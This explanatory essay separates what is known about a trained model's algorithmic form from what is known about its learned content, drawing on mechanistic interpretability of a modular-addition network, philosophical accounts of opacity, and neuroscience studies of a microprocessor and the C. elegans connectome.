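# Knowing a Model's Algorithmic Form and Knowing What Its Weights Encode

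## Which parts of a trained model do its makers understand?

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights. Programmers write the equations that combine the weights with an input to produce an output, and they write the procedure that adjusts the weights. The final values are set by training rather than by the programmers, through repeated small corrections over many examples, and the result is a long list of unlabelled numbers. The makers therefore know from the start how the program works, but they have to investigate what the weights encode, and for large models they have so far learned only a little of it. The phrase "understanding a neural network" covers both kinds of knowledge, and arguments about whether AI systems are safe rely sometimes on one and sometimes on the other.

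### A network that adds

Addition modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A programmer can write this in one line of code. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network to do it from examples, then worked out from the weights how the network did it.

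Their network is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in today's language models. It takes three symbols as input (the numbers a and b and an equals sign) and gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, with the highest-scoring one taken as its answer. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Six equations describe the whole architecture, and a short paragraph describes the training set-up. The matrices in those equations hold roughly 227,000 weights.

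For thousands of rounds the network got the training sums right but did badly on the held-back ones. After about 10,000 rounds its accuracy on the held-back sums climbed to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By then it plainly had some general method of adding, which is in neither the equations nor the training code.

The method turns out to be rotation. Picture a circle with evenly spaced marks, one for each number. The network converts a into one angle and b into another, adds the angles, and finds the mark to which the total points. Going past the last mark leads back to the first, which is just what "modulo" requires. The network holds each angle as a cosine and a sine, and it combines two angles by identities from school trigonometry:

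cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

A modulus of 5 keeps the figures small. The marks then stand 72 degrees apart. To add 4 and 3, take 4 × 72 = 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951, and 3 × 72 = 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588. The first identity gives 0.309 × (−0.809) − (−0.951) × (−0.588) = −0.809, and the second gives 0.588. Those are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the mark for 2, and 7 does leave 2 on division by 5. In the last step the network takes each candidate answer's own angle away from the total and uses the cosine of the difference as that candidate's score:

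| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The right answer scores 1, the most that a cosine can reach.

One circle with 113 marks separates the candidates poorly. If each unit is worth 14/113 of a full turn, a candidate that is 8 away from the right answer scores 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. On a second circle, where each unit is worth 35/113 of a turn, the same wrong candidate scores −0.990. Adding the scores from several circles gives the right answer a clearly higher total than any other candidate. The trained network uses five circles, with frequencies (the number of 113ths of a turn per unit) of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

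The first clue was the presence of periodic patterns throughout the network. When Nanda and colleagues split the matrix that encodes the input numbers into its component waves, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them. A sum of five cosines, one per frequency, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores over all possible sums. Of the 512 units in the network's middle layer, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

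Patterns like these could be by-products of some other method, so the researchers also intervened on the network. Its middle layer affects the scores mainly through ten combinations of units, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten made the network do worse than uniform guessing, while removing everything else halved its error. These results are hard to explain unless the network computes its answers from the sines and cosines and the rest is noise.

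They also trained four more networks with the same set-up but different random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as the weights' starting values. All four add by rotation. One uses the frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, another uses 40, 44 and 53, and no two of the five networks share a full set. Since 113 is prime, a step of any size visits all the marks before it repeats, so many sets of frequencies would work. Nobody could have told from the code which set a given run would produce.

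Later work has found the same structure elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in networks that take pictures of two numbers and generate a picture of their sum, and *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites similar wave-like features in large language models doing arithmetic. The 2025 paper also states that there was still no precise theory of why such features emerge, two years after the reverse-engineering. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since traced how two-layer networks develop their method from the start of training to its finished form, in which many units in effect vote on the answer.

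### The template and the numbers in it

Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* describes a model as a template with blanks, which helps separate what the researchers knew beforehand from what they had to discover. The simplest case is a straight line, y = a·x + b, which might predict ice-cream sales from temperature. The blanks are a and b, and each way of filling them gives a different model.

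A neural network has a longer template and many more blanks. Cotra's smallest example takes in three numbers and gives out two, with two units in between. Each middle unit multiplies the three inputs by three weights, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The two outputs do the same with the middle units' values. The first layer therefore has six weights and the second has four. According to Cotra, the largest networks in regular use had hundreds of billions of weights by 2021.

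The architecture specifies which numbers the program multiplies and adds, in what order, and how many weights there are. A forward pass is one run through those calculations, from input to output. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent is the usual way to lower it. For each weight, the program calculates how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly while the others stayed the same. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Backpropagation is an efficient way to do this calculation for all the weights at once.

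A feature is a property of the input that a model is given or computes, and on which its output depends. In the ice-cream model, temperature is a feature that a person supplied. In the addition network, the cosine of *a* at frequency 14 is a feature that came out of training, and the researchers named it only after finding it.

### What people wrote and what training filled in

In an online discussion, *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher and research fellow at Astera, distinguished the parts of a trained model that people understand from the part they don't. He was replying to Johannes C. Mayer, who hopes to design the algorithms of an intelligent system by hand so that only its model of the world would contain unlabeled numbers. Byrnes answered that machine learning already looks like this. A learning algorithm updates an information repository, and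 an inference algorithm queries it. People wrote both algorithms in legible code, along with the code that defines every state the repository could be in. Once the learning algorithm has run for a while, only the repository's contents are inscrutable.

His own example is the pretraining of a language model, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next piece of a text. The addition network fits the same scheme:

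| Part | Who or what settles it | Addition network | Language model in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space of possible repositories | Programmers | Every way of filling matrices of the chosen sizes | The same, with far larger matrices |
| Learning algorithm | Programmers | Gradient descent on all the training sums at once | Backpropagation and gradient descent on text |
| Inference algorithm | Programmers | A forward pass through six equations | A forward pass through a larger transformer |
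| Contents of the repository | Training | About 227,000 weights | Billions of weights |

The scheme doesn't depend on neural networks. Byrnes notes that the inference algorithm could be a tree search and the repository could be a learned network of probabilities. In the cases people care about most, the repository is much larger than the code. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects. Training leaves that network with millions of weights.

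The inventory needs two qualifications. Byrnes writes that "we fully understand" what backpropagation and the forward pass are doing, which is right about each step. It is harder to explain why a long run of such steps should produce weights that work on new examples, and philosophers count ignorance of this as a separate kind of opacity. The inventory also omits the training data, which greatly influence the contents of the repository. This hardly matters for the addition network, because anyone can list the 3,830 sums, but a language model's data are the part of the process that no person could read through. From here on, "training recipe" means the architecture, the objective that the loss expresses, the learning rule and the data.

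A model's algorithmic form is the set of equations and procedures that all models of the same design share, whatever their weights. Its learned content is what its trained weights encode, including features, facts, goals and any procedures the model learned.

### Where a learned procedure belongs

The last item in that definition, the rotation method of adding by sines and cosines, is learned content because it exists only in the weights. It is easy to confuse with the inference algorithm because it is also an algorithm, with steps in a definite order, and the network carries it out during the forward pass. The inference algorithm is the six equations, which are the same in a network that cannot add at all. Those equations relate to the rotation method roughly as a programming language relates to one program written in it.

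The network's equations stayed the same throughout training, but its weights held two different procedures over the course of the run, both of which gave correct answers on the training sums. Nanda and colleagues traced the change using the five key frequencies they had identified in the finished network. They measured the error at earlier stages with only those frequencies kept, and again with them removed. Up to about round 1,400, the network had memorised the training sums, and the five frequencies played no part. From then until round 9,400, the rotation method developed in the weights while the loss on both the training sums and the held-back sums stayed nearly flat. Between rounds 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost the memorised answers, and only then did it begin to get new sums right.

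At least at this scale, people can know a network's content, even completely enough to write it down. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a person could set the weights of a two-layer network by hand, using cosines with randomly chosen offsets, and that the chance that the network adds correctly approaches certainty as the number of middle units grows. Whoever built a network that way would know its content as well as its form, but nobody builds language models that way. The researchers who analyzed the addition network say it took a great deal of manual work, and their measures apply only to small networks on this one task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer trained networks, still names grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

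For nearly every model in use, people therefore know the full algorithmic form but only parts of what the weights encode. One can tell from the six equations alone that the addition network will always return 113 scores, that every sum takes the same number of multiplications, and that the three input symbols can influence one another only in the attention layer, the part of a transformer that passes information between positions. All of this holds at rounds 0, 1,400 and 40,000. But one cannot tell from the equations whether the network has memorised its sums or can add, which is what a user would most want to know.

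## Are not knowing how a model learns and not knowing what it learned two different problems?

Someone who has read all of the addition network's code may still not know that its weights encode rotation, or why gradient descent led them to do so. Philosophers of science call such gaps in knowledge opacity. Many start from Paul Humphreys's definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning those that bear on what the person is trying to find out. The two gaps are different problems, because for some models one exists without the other. But writers on opacity distinguish them in different ways, and some use the same phrase for opposite claims about the same kind of network.

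### The main vocabularies

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) identified three things people may want when they ask for a transparent model. A model is simulatable if a person, given the input and the weights, can work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation, as when a step in a decision tree (a flowchart of questions) picks out patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The third, algorithmic transparency, is a property of the learning algorithm. For a linear model, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data not yet collected.

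By these standards, the addition network is not simulatable, since nobody could work through all its weights by hand in a reasonable time. It became largely decomposable once Nanda and colleagues matched most of its middle units to simple formulas. Lipton doubts that simpler designs, even linear models, always meet these standards better.

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency in scientific computing in general, from climate models to neural networks. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. People can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists knew what their two standard software packages were supposed to compute,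 but they missed coding errors until a team compared the results. A balloon-borne telescope can run faultless code and still record corrupted data, because cosmic rays flip bits in its circuits.

Creel adds in a note that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the system learns, and that functional transparency applies to both. In deep networks (those with many layers), people know how the learning algorithm works but not how the learned algorithm reaches a classification.

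Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, built his 2022 account of opacity around a similar contrast. H-opacity is not knowing how a network learns, meaning how it changes its input–output function in response to data. W-opacity is not knowing what it learned, mainly the complex features of the data that drive its success.

A year later, Anders Søgaard proposed a different pair of terms. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its training data produced its weights. Søgaard's analogy is a doctor who might explain a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by saying that past patients with identical symptoms had cancer. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists Boge's and Søgaard's pairs among several "related but inequivalent" distinctions.

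The same discovery can fall under different headings in these schemes. Google researchers once used an image classifier to turn random noise, step by step, into pictures that it would label as dumbbells. The pictures showed dumbbells along with the forearms and biceps lifting them. Creel classes this as a gain in run transparency, because it exposed a peculiarity of the training photographs. In Boge's terms, the researchers had discovered something about what the network learned.

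### Boge's case for two dimensions

Boge holds that training is opaque in two ways, because researchers may not know how a model learns (h-opacity) or what it learned (w-opacity). To show that w-opacity is not just a form of h-opacity, he tests whether the two are independent. Researchers must be able to address each kind with its own set of variables, the two sets must share no members, and they must refer to distinct features of training. Weights, layers and activation functions describe the method, while particle masses and protein substructures describe the task. The test is met if at least one study addresses each kind of opacity using only that kind's variables.

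His study of "how" is Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), which follows a network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output, through training. It uses mutual information, I(A;B), which measures in bits how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. For each hidden layer T, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted I(T;X), the information the layer holds about the input X, against I(T;Y), the information it holds about the correct answer Y.

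To see how to read such a plot, suppose X is one of eight equally likely points, four on the left and four on the right, and Y is the side it is on. X then contains 3 bits of information and Y contains 1. A layer that copies its input sits at (3, 1) on the plot, and a layer that keeps only the side sits at (1, 1).

The network in the study had seven hidden layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2, and its inputs were patterns of dots on a sphere. In the first phase of training, the layers gained information about the answer, and in the second they lost information about the input. In the small case, the second phase would take a layer from (3, 1) towards (1, 1). The two phases would have looked the same for almost anything the dots could have represented.

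Other researchers disputed the result. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) recounts a 2018 critique that attributed the shape of the plot to the network's activation function, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. The critics did not find the same shape with units that replace negative totals with zero. The 2022 paper itself found both phases in a network that classifies handwritten digits. Boge considers the dispute unimportant for his purpose, and he is right to, because even a mistaken account of the phases is an account of how networks learn and does not refer to what the inputs mean.

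For "what", Boge turns to particle physics, where researchers must pick out the rare collisions that produced a particle of interest (the signal) from a mass of ordinary ones (the background). Detectors supply low-level features, such as the part of a particle's momentum at right angles to the beam. From these, physicists calculate high-level features by non-linear formulas. If a particle decays into two others before it reaches the detector, for example, its mass m follows from their energies and momenta (in units where the speed of light is 1):

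m² = (E₁ + E₂)² − |p₁ + p₂|²

In *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning* (2014), Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson compared how well deep networks, shallow networks and boosted decision trees (which add up many small trees) separated signal from background in simulated collisions. The shallow networks and the trees did much better with both high-level and low-level features than with low-level features alone. The deep networks beat them using only the low-level features, and adding the high-level features improved their results only modestly. The researchers concluded that deep networks learn on their own the insight that physicists had put into the high-level features by hand.

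That conclusion rests on scores, which are good evidence that the deep networks recovered most of the useful information in quantities like the mass, but do not show whether any unit computes a mass.

In *What is the Machine Learning?* (2017), Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek set out to identify what information a network uses. Their method, data planing (named after the smoothing of wood), removes one quantity from the data and measures how much worse a network then does. Suppose 200 signal events have low mass and 800 have high mass, while 900 background events have low mass and 100 have high mass. If each event gets a weight of 1 divided by the number of events in its group, each of the four groups has a total weight of 1, so mass alone no longer helps to separate signal from background.

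Their networks had to distinguish electron–positron pairs produced by a hypothetical new boson from pairs produced by a photon. When the boson interacted equally with left-handed and right-handed particles (handedness relates a particle's spin to its motion), the networks could no longer distinguish the pairs once the researchers had planed away the mass. When the boson interacted only with left-handed particles, the networks kept some of their ability, because the electron's rapidity, a measure of motion along the beam, was usually larger in magnitude than the positron's. Removing the difference in rapidity as well as the mass left the networks close to guessing. Chang and colleagues add that planing the mass and both rapidities together could account for the little ability that remained.

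Boge then compares the variables in the two studies. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured information in hidden layers and treated the inputs as fixed stand-ins. Chang and colleagues varied physical quantities and measured overall performance, without needing to examine layers or the course of training. The two sets of variables do not overlap, so the two kinds of opacity are independent by Boge's criterion.

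This matters to Boge because he thinks only w-opacity stands in the way of scientific understanding. H-opacity resembles the opacity of computer simulations, which scientists often tolerate without much loss. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, for example, even a mild preference for similar neighbours produces separate districts, and scientists can learn this from a program in any language or from counters on a chessboard. But a physicist may need to know which features a network has found in the data to explain the data.

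### Does the independence hold?

Boge's criterion does not fully support the conclusion he draws from it. A physicist can study a gas by measuring its temperature or by tracking the speeds of its molecules. These variables do not overlap, yet for a given gas the speeds determine the temperature. Boge could reply that temperature and molecular speed are not distinct features of the gas, but then someone would have to settle what counts as distinct before applying the criterion. His studies also concern different networks with different tasks. They show that researchers can ask the two questions separately, but not that a full answer to one would leave the other open.

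Models with only one of the gaps provide better evidence, and Søgaard supplies some. He takes a model that everyone considers transparent, adds a single property, and checks whether the model becomes opaque. One example is Naive Bayes, a simple classifier whose parameters are proportions counted from the training data, such as the share of positive reviews that contain the word "good". If the classifier had a million parameters, nobody could grasp why it classifies an input as it does, so it would be inference-opaque. It would not be training-opaque, because anyone could recount any of the proportions.

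The reverse case is a network with two weights. A person can easily follow its calculations, but if it learned from thousands of examples in a random, unrecorded order, nobody can say how those examples produced its weights. Søgaard concludes that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque, and that learning in small batches is enough to make it training-opaque unless the order of the data is guaranteed to make no difference.

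He also gives an argument that doesn't rely on a special model. Random initialisation could, by an extremely unlikely accident, produce exactly the weights that another network reached by training. The two networks would be equally hard to interpret, although one was never trained. So the difficulty of interpreting a set of weights cannot depend on how they were produced.

The addition network is a less contrived example, because researchers could identify its method before they had a precise theory of why training produces it.

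Knowing how a model learns can still help explain what it learned, and vice versa. Boge concedes that many studies reduce both opacities at once, though unequally, and that reducing h-opacity is sometimes a good first step towards reducing w-opacity. In the work on the addition network, knowing what the network had learned helped explain how it learned. Nanda and colleagues could chart the hidden growth of the rotation method only because they already knew which frequencies to look for. Their account of the learning process used variables taken from what the network had learned, so it would fail Boge's test of disjoint sets, yet it is one of the clearest accounts of learning anyone has produced. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests that understanding the learning process should also help explain the learned function, since the function is a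 direct product of that process.

### Is w-opacity peculiar to deep networks?

Boge presents w-opacity as what sets deep learning apart. Søgaard doubts this because people commonly call other learned models inference-opaque too. These include some kernel machines, which predict by a weighted sum of similarities to stored training examples, and ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models. Søgaard argues that if only deep networks are w-opaque, w-opacity must differ subtly from inference-opacity, but he doesn't say how.

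Boge mainly contrasts deep networks with simulations and other traditional scientific models, where scientists begin with a concept of the thing they are modelling. Kernel machines are consistent with that contrast, but they count against the stronger claim about deep networks, and the 2014 physics results support only part of that claim. Deep networks depended less than their rivals on features that physicists had built by hand. That difference is real but one of degree, since boosted trees that work from raw momenta have also learned something that nobody had built in.

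For Boge, models are tools that people use, so a network contains no model of its data unless scientists construct one by interpreting it, and talk of an "internal model" is a metaphor. He wants to know which properties of the data matter, but learned content is broader because it also includes procedures. Any network that adds correctly modulo 113 uses the same information from its inputs, whatever its method, so planing could not distinguish a network that uses rotation from a perfect lookup table. Someone could remove the w-opacity in Boge's sense and still not know how the trained network computes its answers.

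Planing also depends on researchers thinking of the right quantity to remove. Chang and colleagues had simulated data and well-understood physics to draw on. Boge is more worried that a network trained without labels might one day flag an unknown phenomenon using features for which physicists have no concept, leaving them with no variable to test.

### Opposite uses of "algorithmic transparency"

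Lipton says that modern deep learning lacks algorithmic transparency. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, write that the procedure for training a deep network is algorithmically transparent. These claims seem to contradict each other because they apply different standards.

Duede and Davey adopt Creel's functional transparency under the name "algorithmic". They ask whether people know the procedure and can follow it. People plainly do, since students in a first machine-learning course often have to write backpropagation themselves. Lipton asks whether anyone understands why the procedure works and can guarantee in advance that it will work on a new problem. There are proofs for linear models, but for deep networks he found only heuristics that do well in practice. People can therefore know and follow the procedure for training a deep network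 without understanding why it works or being able to guarantee that it will.

Duede and Davey consider the trained network opaque, and they explain why by contrasting it with a famous proof. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map by having a computer check 1,834 particular graphs, which took over a month. The program checked each graph as the two mathematicians would have, only faster, and they could in principle say what it was doing at any moment. Suppose instead that a neural network with a perfect record on other graphs classifies all 1,834 as colourable. An observer may be able to say which graph it is working on, but not how it is evaluating that graph. For Duede and Davey, the result is then at best evidence from a reliable instrument, and a mathematician who relies on it has not gained knowledge by reasoning. They add that a network can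 provide such knowledge if it outputs a proof and a program whose steps people understand checks the proof, which does not require anyone to know what the network has learned.

Duede had already applied Creel's levels to trained networks. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023), he grants that a network's mathematical details are fully open to inspection, but holds that it is impossible to identify the high-level rules by which the network turns inputs into outputs. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), he attributes this to the algorithm developing autonomously during training. This claim is too strong, because the rotation method also developed during training and researchers identified it. A network's makers don't know its algorithm beforehand because it develops during training, but whether they can find it later depends on the network and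 their tools.

### What explanation methods explain

Researchers in explainable AI build tools to make a model's outputs understandable. One of these, LIME, fits a simple linear model to a complicated model's behaviour around a single case. Applied to a diagnostic system, it might list sneezing, headache and the absence of fatigue as the factors that led to a diagnosis of flu. Creel counts this as a partial gain in functional transparency, useful to a doctor who wants a reason. But the diagnostic system never builds that linear model or reaches its diagnosis from a short list of symptoms.

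Gim (2026), in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, applies Boge's distinction to explainable AI as a whole. Gim argues that methods reduce opacity in different ways, and that many mainly make the computation visible, which reduces h-opacity, but leave the structure of what the model learned largely unresolved, so w-opacity remains. Gim also argues that trust based on explanations requires access to the learned structures that produce a model's outputs, and that a record of accurate predictions can't replace this access.

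Gim's argument matches Boge's terms only loosely, because seeing a model's computation is not the same as understanding how it learns. The argument fits better with Greif's terms in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, where h-opacity is ignorance of how a model operates and w-opacity is ignorance of what it represents. Greif regards the two as partly independent, though often connected in practice. On Greif's reading, "how" covers the trained network's calculations, while Boge uses it only for the way the network changes in response to data.

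Boge, in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, is more hopeful about the tools than Gim. He thinks they can help uncover the variables a model relies on, and cites physicists who have matched a network's decisions with quantities they understand. He adds that these successes have come on well-understood benchmark data and that novel data may be much harder. A list of the relevant variables might satisfy Boge as an explanation, but Gim also wants the structure that combines them.

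He also notes that people can usually look up a model's algorithm and its general mathematical form, leaving aside its parameter values, unless the code is proprietary. Knowing this algorithmic form answers neither of his questions. Training dynamics, meaning how the weights change over a run and why they end up where they do, fall between form and learned content. The various terms match these three categories only roughly, and a dash means an author has no separate term.

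| Author | Algorithmic form | Training dynamics | Learned content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | — | Algorithmic transparency | Simulatability, decomposability |
| Creel | Functional transparency of the learning algorithm; structural transparency of its code | Run transparency, in part | Functional transparency of the learned algorithm |
| Boge | — | H-opacity | W-opacity (features of the data) |
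| Søgaard | — | Training-opacity | Inference-opacity |
| Duede and Davey | Algorithmic and structural transparency of the training procedure | — | Algorithmic and structural opacity of the trained model |

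## What has neuroscience found about understanding a system that learns?

Neuroscientists study learning systems that nobody programmed, so they have to discover even the algorithmic form. Lillicrap and Kording argue that they should look for the form first, based on a comparison between brains and artificial networks. People who build image classifiers understand the code, but they can explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog only by pointing to its weights and the operations on them. If this is true of a network that anyone can inspect completely, Lillicrap and Kording see no reason to expect better with brains.

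### Three rules for tic-tac-toe, none for Go

Lillicrap and Kording's explanation depends on compressibility, which is how far a description can be shortened and still work. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules cannot be beaten. Nobody has found a similarly small set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of reasonably probable Go games at 10^1,600, assuming 800 moves with 100 options at each. A rule that excluded half of them would still leave 5 × 10^1,599. They think any small set of rules for Go, however chosen, will leave out a lot of information about how to play better.

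Knowledge of everyday things is just as hard to shorten. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. These facts don't follow from one another, and presumably nobody is born knowing them. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and may know as much about many of them. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that most of the information in a working mind or image classifier comes from such peculiarities of the world. A description short enough for a person to grasp would leave most of them out and so perform badly. They add that, as of 2019, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the smaller networks were unreadable.

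The addition network is consistent with this argument. Its 227,000 weights reduce to two trigonometric identities and five frequencies, but modular addition is itself a short rule. Lillicrap and Kording expect good models wherever the world is simple, such as for the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head moves. Success with addition is therefore weak evidence that anyone could write down what a language model has learned.

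Some neuroscientists hope for a description at a middle level, like the one physicists have for gases. Temperature and pressure predict much of what a gas will do, even though nobody can list the state of every atom. Lillicrap and Kording reject the analogy. Averaging over the atoms of a gas discards little because they are all alike and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that in effect goes back to the animal's birth. They accept that a rough model of, say, eye movements could be useful, but they deny that any compact model could do what brains do in surroundings that have no compact description themselves.

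This argument concerns everything a system knows taken together, and it is weaker for questions about a single item. A telephone directory doesn't compress into a few rules either, but anyone can look up a number in it because the names are in alphabetical order. Trained weights have no such index, and whether someone can make one is a separate question from whether their contents can be compressed.

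Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to focus on anatomy, development and the rules by which connections change with experience. For example, they suggest that people who map wiring look for large-scale structure and recurring circuit patterns, because genes probably specify these, and worry less about exactly which neuron connects to which, because that is probably learned. They are hopeful because the human genome holds at most 6 billion bits. But that is 750 megabytes, and they estimate that a person's knowledge of their own language takes up only a little over one megabyte. The genome's instructions for the brain are short only if most of the genome is redundant or unrelated to brains, which they think is the case.

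### What the learning rules leave out

Lillicrap and Kording judge a description by what it lets people build and change. By that standard, the training recipe is more useful than the weights. Someone given a trained image classifier could do little with it beyond its one task unless they also knew the recipe, which would let them train a new network for a different task.

The rules of learning aren't enough for someone who wants to know about one particular brain. Suppose a dog once bit one of two identical twins. The rules may explain how a bite produces a lasting fear of dogs, but both twins have the same rules, so we can't work out from them which twin is afraid. We might be able to if we also had a full record of each twin's experiences, but no such record exists, and Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody can straightforwardly communicate the data behind a trained network. They advise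 neuroscientists to leave aside most learned content for now, which includes what a person believes or wants. This advice may help neuroscience progress, but it doesn't make questions about that content less important.

Behaviour provides some of the missing information, but often too little, so some questions about content can only be answered by examining the system's internals. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But it would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. An emulation, which by their definition reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs,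 would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

Methods for looking inside a brain are hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the standard methods on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This processor ran early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari Video Game System. Enthusiasts had already photographed the chip, traced the connections of its 3,510 transistors and written a simulator accurate enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated three of the games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as if they were an animal's behaviours.

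One method was to make lesions, the equivalent of studying patients with brain damage. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. A neuroscientist might call one of these a Donkey Kong transistor, but that would be misleading, because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and a game fails to start when it needs an operation that the disabled transistor performs. Jonas and Kording thought the results were unlikely to carry over to a fourth game.

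Then they looked at tuning, which in neuroscience is how a neuron's activity varies with some property of a stimulus. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning, with curves like those in papers on vision. But they knew from the design that none of the five transistors they show had a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The apparent tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

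Their other analyses went the same way:

| Analysis | Result | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several distinct "types" | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Averaging activity over regions | Region-specific rhythms resembling brain signals | The rhythms are side effects of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some correct links, but in Pitfall none from the accumulator to the registers | The accumulator does affect the registers |
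| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the read–write signal | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

An engineering student learns that a processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, combines numbers held in registers and stores the result. Jonas and Kording had every connection and every voltage, but they could not recover that account with these methods.

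All three games run on the same transistors, and they differ only because of the programs that the chip reads from memory. The processor is therefore closer to a network's algorithmic form than to its learned content, and the analyses failed to recover even a form that a small team of people had designed. However, the test was especially hard for lesions, because starting a game involves many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single calculation. A processor also doesn't learn, and they warn against generalising too freely from it to brains.

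### The worm's wiring

The chip's wiring diagram was enough to simulate it perfectly because all its transistors work in a known way. Neurons don't all work in a known way, and researchers have dealt with this problem longest in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has some 300 neurons. In 1986, after 15 years of work, a team published its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons, with about 5,000 chemical synapses. Researchers have since made about ten more reconstructions from individual worms. OpenWorm, a project begun in 2011 to simulate the whole animal, can produce basic crawling, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that it doesn't yet reproduce the worm's full behaviour, which includes following chemical trails and learning. The modellers had measurements for only a few of the ion channels that shape a neuron's electrical activity,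 and borrowed many values from other species.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how far the worm's wiring predicts what its neurons do. They bred worms whose neurons fire in response to light and glow when active, then stimulated neurons one by one in 113 animals and recorded the activity of other neurons in the head. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, a signal reliably passed from the first neuron to the second. A large fraction of the pairs with a direct synapse reliably showed no response.

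A signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, so a fair comparison has to include every route. Randi and colleagues built a simulation using synapse counts from the connectome and estimated the sign of each connection (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But across all pairs, R² was below zero, which means the predictions were worse than guessing the average response every time. Agreement improved when the researchers fitted the connection strengths and signs to their own measurements, though it remained poor.

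The wiring fails to predict some signals partly because worm neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing molecules that drift to other cells. The neuron RID has few and weak outgoing connections, yet stimulating it strongly activated three kinds of neuron that the wiring predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that can't release these molecules normally, those responses shrank or disappeared, and the wiring predicted the mutants' signals somewhat better than it predicted those of normal worms. Randi and colleagues' measured map also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the synapse counts or the simulation. The worms were immobilised and less active than normal ones. Some of the mismatch may come from wrong assumptions in the simulation, but the finding that some pairs of neurons have synapses and pass no signal doesn't depend on a simulation.

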